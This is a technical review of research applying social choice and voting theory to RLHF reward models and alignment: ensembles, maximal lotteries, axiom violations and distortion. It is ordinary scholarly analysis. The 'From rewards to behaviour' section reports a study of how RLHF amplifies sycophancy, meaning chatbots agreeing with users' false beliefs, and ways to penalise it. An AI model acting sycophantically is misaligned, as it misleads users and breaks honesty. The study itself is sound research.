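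In the 70–30 case, the first model prefers y, so q is 1 and the difference is −0.3. The next model fits this negative target best by preferring z. Recalculating the weights then gives 0.7 to the first model and 0.3 to the second. With many pairs, the procedure is a heuristic and may miss the best ensemble.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several votes per comparison.

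| Dataset | Comparisons | Voters | Average votes per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Existing reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

The baseline was the lowest possible error for any single reward function that counts as a yes-or-no vote, rather than the error of a trained model. A reward function reaches that minimum by siding with the majority on every pair. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

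No single trained model of that kind could beat the baseline, but an ensemble can beat it without learning anything. An ensemble of any reward function and its exact opposite, each with a weight of one half, always has a q of 0.5. The algebra shows that its average error is below the baseline whenever the average majority is under 75%. Given the averages in the table, this ensemble would beat the baseline easily on MultiPref and narrowly on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore better evidence that the method learned something, although PersonalLLM's voters were not people. The experiments did not include a comparison with Bradley–Terry scores read as probabilities, which would have been a harder test.

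A second experiment tested whether the reward models really differed. Each one ranked 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts, and the rankings differed substantially, though least on Reddit TL;DR. The group then looked at each model's top-scoring answers to a few hand-picked prompts. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, one model gave its highest score to an answer about spiritual guidance and another to an answer saying that history confirms some parts. All the answers were cautious. The group used these top-scoring answers as a substitute for training separate policies.

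### Objections and replies

Pooled comparisons can't reveal the true mix of opinions, because different mixes can produce the same results. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. The results would be the same if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, but then C would be nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only for some ensemble that matches the data. They add that learning people's favourites among three or more answers would require asking for rankings or top choices.

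The limitation matters because the paper describes each reward function as a coherent viewpoint. Calibration checks each pair separately, so a reward function could combine one group's opinions on taxation with another group's opinions on religion and match no real person's views.

Calibrated rewards can also produce uncalibrated policies. In the 70–30 case, suppose each reward function scores its preferred answer one point higher and the starting model finds the two answers equally likely. Training with a β of 1 gives one policy that chooses y over z 73% of the time and another that does so 27% of the time. Weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the two policies together choose y 59% of the time instead of 70%. If the starting model makes z ten times as likely as y, the figure drops to 16%.

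The group replies that a definition based on policies would depend on the starting model and be much harder to analyse, and that the gap closes as training puts more weight on reward. That is true, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that strong optimisation can concentrate a policy on a few high-reward answers. The training that makes the mixture accurate may therefore reduce the variety within each policy.

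The group wants a small ensemble partly because several policies cost more than one to train, store and run, and each extra reward model needs its own round of training. It opposes building a model for every user because full personalisation could reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. It also doesn't want to sort annotators into demographic groups, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A small ensemble only partly answers the worry about echo chambers, because users who choose their own policy can still choose the one that agrees with them.

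Someone must also decide how to use the policies. The paper's options follow Sorensen's three forms: show answers from all the policies or merge them into one statement, pick the policy that suits the user, or draw a policy at random using the weights. If users split 70–30, drawing at random gives 58% of them the answer they prefer (0.7² + 0.3²), while always following the majority would satisfy 70% and matching each user correctly would satisfy everyone.

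The paper recommends random draws mainly for creative work, and says that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a separate project that offers decision-makers a small portfolio of policies. These are selected to stay close to optimal under many aggregation rules, but people would still have to choose among the policies.

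### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists used random choice earlier, to resolve majority cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three options A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option a rule selects, two thirds of people prefer a specific other option.

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options instead. The margin of y over z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A lottery is maximal if an option drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against every fixed option. In this cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Against A, for example, B loses by a third, C wins by a third and A ties, so the average margin is zero.

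If one option beats every other, however, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, even if it wins each contest by only 51 to 49. Maximal lotteries therefore preserve disagreement only when majorities conflict, whereas a calibrated ensemble would still represent the 49%. They are appealing as a replacement for the Borda count. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three fifths of the population ranked B first, but RLHF converged almost entirely on R, which had the higher Borda count. A method based on maximal lotteries converged on B. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same principle to policy training.

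*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Shapira, Halpern and Procaccia co-authored, applies the idea to comparing AI models. Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect people's votes between two models' answers and usually fit Bradley–Terry scores to those votes. A maximal lottery would instead return a set of top models with probabilities. Adding exact copies of a model would not change the total probability of that model and its copies.

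They found that the lottery can be very sensitive to who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks model 1. If they cast 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each.

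Their remedy, a robust lottery, makes the worst result across a range of possible voter mixes as good as it can be. If any mix is possible in this example, the robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. It wins at least 40% of the time in either language against any opponent. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

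Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. For the five model pairs with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one comparison, the robust lottery spread its probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. Results were similar on HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic groups.

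Unlike pairwise calibration, this method requires a group label for each vote. In the LMArena data, the only such label was language, so the guarantee there does not protect a minority within a language group.

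## Do these theorems apply to the reward models that companies train?

Most critics address the research programme as a whole without naming Shapira, and several of them want more social choice theory in alignment. They disagree mainly about which parts of the theory apply to alignment.

### Elections and training data

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters who rank them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list how RLHF differs. The possible prompts and answers are unlimited, each annotator sees very few of them, and the annotators may not represent the public. Reward learning must also produce a function that scores answers nobody has seen, instead of choosing a winner as an election does. Dai and Fleisig conclude that the classical results need adjustment before they apply to RLHF.

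Halpern and colleagues concede much of this in their 2026 survey. They say that classical theory misses two features of alignment. The first is generalization to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. The second is that people use the final policy, not the reward model, and a reward model that satisfies an axiom may still produce a policy that violates it.

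These differences weaken the guarantees more than they weaken the failure results. Ge and colleagues showed that standard fitting can override a unanimous preference even when it has every annotator's choice on every pair, and sparser data would not fix that. The good properties of leximax Copeland, however, cover only the answers in the data, and a reward model is used to score other answers.

Dai and Fleisig also rewrite some axioms to fit the new setting. Their version of unanimity covers unseen answers and unseen people. If everyone in the population values answer a above answer b by more than a margin ε, a's reward must exceed b's by more than ε. Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces the majority with an average. If people value a above b by more than ε on average, a's reward must again exceed b's by more than ε.

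The option with the highest average utility may not be the one most people prefer. If 60 people prefer a by one point and 40 prefer b by two, the majority favours a, but b's average utility is 0.2 points higher. A reward equal to the population's average utility would satisfy both definitions perfectly, so the rewritten axioms leave little doubt about which rule to use. The difficulty is then measuring how strongly people feel, which pairwise choices barely reveal.

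### How often do the failures occur?

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF has produced such useful chatbots if it violates nearly every majority axiom. They answer that developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair, since a second would double the cost. They prove that if exactly one annotator judges each pair, and each answer can take its own score, standard fitting satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Every recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many contests it won, and Borda gives the same ranking as Copeland.

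The theorem is correct, but when each pair of answers gets only one label, the "majority" in it is a single person. In the earlier example, 55 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Suppose one annotator, chosen at random for each pair, judges that pair. A wins both of its contests about 30% of the time, and B wins both of its contests 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the three judgments form a cycle and all the scores are equal. The reward model is faithful to its labels in every case, yet A, which the majority of the population prefers, comes first only about 30% of the time. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar prompts will also tend to average such labels, so its scores will again depend on vote shares and its ranking will be something like the Borda count's.

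Xiao and colleagues call the consistency they found in current methods "largely incidental", a by-product of tight annotation budgets, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair. They proved that using majority labels satisfies unanimity as well as the majority axioms if every annotator ranks all the answers and each answer can take its own score. The contrary result from Ge's group applies to reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of features.

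Nasipuri and colleagues have measured how often trained reward models violate the axioms for a simple case. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 of these elections, converted each statement into 768 features with a ready-made text-embedding model, and fitted linear rewards.

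| Fitting method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear program that penalises reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second row shows that these features could express nearly all the majority preferences, so the choice of loss function caused most of the reversals. But the test was easy for the linear program, which directly targets the quantity in the table and requires the preferred answer to lead by only 0.00001. The researchers also scored it on the same comparisons they used to fit it. A majority in a group of five can be as narrow as three to two, and many people would not mind if a reward model reversed that.

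The 2.24% reversal rate is harder to excuse because it comes from real human judgments. Standard fitting reversed about one in 45 of the pairs on which all five people agreed. The model was linear with frozen features, and a company's reward model could do better or worse. Making the model larger may not help by itself. Dong and colleagues often found the best fit at an intermediate number of features when they tested reward learning on Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers).

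### Average welfare instead of axioms

Another way to judge alignment methods is to ignore rankings and measure how well off people are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this using distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 4 means that people get, on average, a quarter of the benefit they could have had. Theorists usually report the highest distortion across all the populations that could have produced the data.

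The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with precision η. Someone who values y at u and z at v picks y with probability σ(η(u − v)). When η is large, people reliably pick what they prefer, so less can be inferred from their choices about how much they prefer it.

An invented example with η = 10 shows how choosing the answer that wins more comparisons can reduce welfare. One fifth of people value answer y at 1 and answer z at 0, so they almost always pick y. The other four fifths value y at 0 and z at 0.06, so they pick z about 65% of the time. Across both groups, z wins 52% of comparisons. But y has an average utility of 0.2 and z only 0.048, so a policy that always gives the winning answer has a distortion of about 4.2.

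No rule can avoid this kind of loss. Halpern and colleagues report that Gölz's group proved that if each annotator contributes one comparison, every rule has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, which applies the maximal-lottery principle to policies, achieves that limit. RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a higher worst-case distortion, at least about η and at most a constant multiple of η².

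With the penalty restored, RLHF can do far worse. Gölz's group found that distortion can grow exponentially with η. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced this growth to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the starting model tends to produce. They studied a version of RLHF that clips rewards, which limits how extreme a score can be. Their measure of mismatch, B, is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If some answer is ten times as common in the comparison data as in the model's output, B is at least 2.3.

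| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 |
| RLHF without the penalty | Between about η and a multiple of η² |
| RLHF with the penalty and mismatched data | Can grow exponentially with η |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and mismatch B | Roughly proportional to ηB in a typical regime |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and no mismatch | At most a multiple of η |

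The newer paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second reads better as a refinement of the first than as a rebuttal. The newer paper also gives developers a reason to check whether their starting model wrote the answers that annotators compared. In the standard procedure it did, so there should be little mismatch. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's answers have more reason to worry, although the paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

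"Decent" here means close to the best that pairwise choices allow, which may still be poor. With η = 10, even the best rule loses about four fifths of the achievable welfare in the worst case. Nash learning's advantage over well-run RLHF is then at most a constant factor, which is a rather weak reason to replace the whole training method.

Collecting better data might help more. According to the survey, two groups of researchers found that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, which one comparison each can't reveal. Developers could then optimise for average welfare or a more egalitarian goal. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

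Distortion also depends on the contestable assumption that everyone's utilities share a common scale, so that one person's 0.2 counts the same as another's. Much of voting theory developed to avoid such comparisons between people.

### From rewards to behaviour

Shapira has also studied the gap between reward and policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 ICML paper by Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia, is about chatbots that agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. This problem has more to do with biased feedback than with voting axioms, since it would arise even if annotators never disagreed with one another, as long as they all liked being told they were right.

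The condition for amplification follows from the earlier formula for the trained policy. A little training makes agreement with the user more common if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. For example, if a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every answer that doesn't agree, training with a β of 1 raises the rate of agreement to 29%, and a β of 5 raises it to 75%.

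A penalty on agreement can cancel the effect. In this example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of each agreeing answer returns the rate to 20%. In general, the smallest change to the trained policy that stops the increase, measured by KL divergence, is to reduce the probabilities of all agreeing answers by the same factor, which amounts to a fixed penalty for each prompt. To apply it, developers need a way to recognise agreement, and they must decide when agreement is a fault, since users are often right.

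Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, including Procaccia but not Shapira, go further in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) and judge a policy entirely by its effect on each person's welfare. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the model chooses between two answers, and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. Under these assumptions, they proved that each person's total welfare under standard RLHF is the same, on average, as under a simple procedure that picks an annotator at random for each question and does what that annotator would do.

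This makes the unanimity failure seem less serious. In the earlier example with six answers, both groups preferred c′ to c, but the fitted rewards give c′ only a 48% chance of being chosen over c, whereas a randomly chosen annotator would always choose it. Both groups therefore lose a little on that pair, but the theorem implies that each gains exactly as much on the other pairs. Someone who cares only about totals has no reason to object to the reversal.

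Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that under the random-annotator procedure, nobody can gain by lying if annotators always pick the answer they prefer. They also proved that the procedure is "unanimous", meaning it gives people what they want when all their preferences are identical. (Ge's group uses a stronger unanimity condition, which applies to any pair of answers on which people agree.) But the procedure ignores how much people care, so a small group with a great deal at stake can lose badly to a large group with a mild preference, and the worst-case distortion has no upper limit.

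The equivalence also depends on how strong the training is. In a choice between two answers, it holds when β is 1 and the starting model gives them equal probability. Stronger training makes the policy pick the majority's answer more often than a randomly chosen annotator would.

Wojtowicz's group applied these ideas to the Community Alignment dataset, using linear preferences fitted to 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot answers. Some annotators ended up worse off under simulated RLHF than if the model had chosen at random, and the same happened under the policy with the highest average welfare. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, but it lowered average welfare. The calculation reduced each answer to 15 features, so it illustrates who might lose from a rule but doesn't estimate how much harm any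 real chatbot does.

### Are preferences the right input?

Applying these theorems means treating annotators' choices as something like votes. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who might extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about moral or social facts, or have authority over what the system does. Social choice theory fits the third role best. If annotators are only applying a company's guidelines, one who disagrees with the rest has probably made a mistake, and averaging away mistakes is sensible.

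In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raise a more fundamental philosophical objection, arguing that preferences are a poor target for alignment. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

Constitutional AI moves some way in this direction by using written principles, which also leaves fewer human comparisons for a voting rule to combine. Halpern and colleagues reply that a constitution raises the same problem, because it combines people's views about principles, and someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict.

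The second half of that reply is convincing, since a model that weighs helpfulness against harmlessness has to trade them off somehow. The first half holds only if many people have a say. It fits Zhi-Xuan's negotiated standards well, as well as experiments in which the public helps write a constitution. When a company's staff write the document themselves, there may be no votes to aggregate, and the main issue is who has the right to decide, which an axiom about aggregation can't settle.

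Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, writes as a practitioner but not an independent one, having co-written the 2024 position paper with Conitzer. In *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a post for the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert admits having had "no idea" that fields such as social choice theory existed to study these problems until being invited to the December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Lambert recommends combining social choice theory with RLHF as a good subject for academics, and hopes they could make training more transparent about its goals and then "probably" use that to improve the models.

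Lambert's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, presents comparisons as a way to improve abilities that nobody knows how to score. In one example, students judge which of two chatbots wrote the better poem about an optimistic goldfish. Readers will differ without either side being wrong, so even the everyday use of preference data involves the kind of disagreement the theorems address.

There is little evidence about what companies do. Xiao's group cites OpenAI's 2022 account of training InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, in which annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. If only one person ranks the answers to a prompt, there are no differing rankings to combine for that prompt, and any aggregation happens across prompts. Halpern's group says that many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers. The two accounts imply different voting rules. *A Survey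 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the links between social choice and proposed replacements such as Nash learning remain "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

Outsiders can't easily find out more. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that OpenAI discloses too little about RLHF for anyone to meaningfully evaluate how its deployed systems treat different viewpoints. To work out which theorems apply to a company's model, a researcher would need to know at least how many people judge each pair of answers, whether the company merges their votes, where the answers come from and how strongly training favours high rewards.
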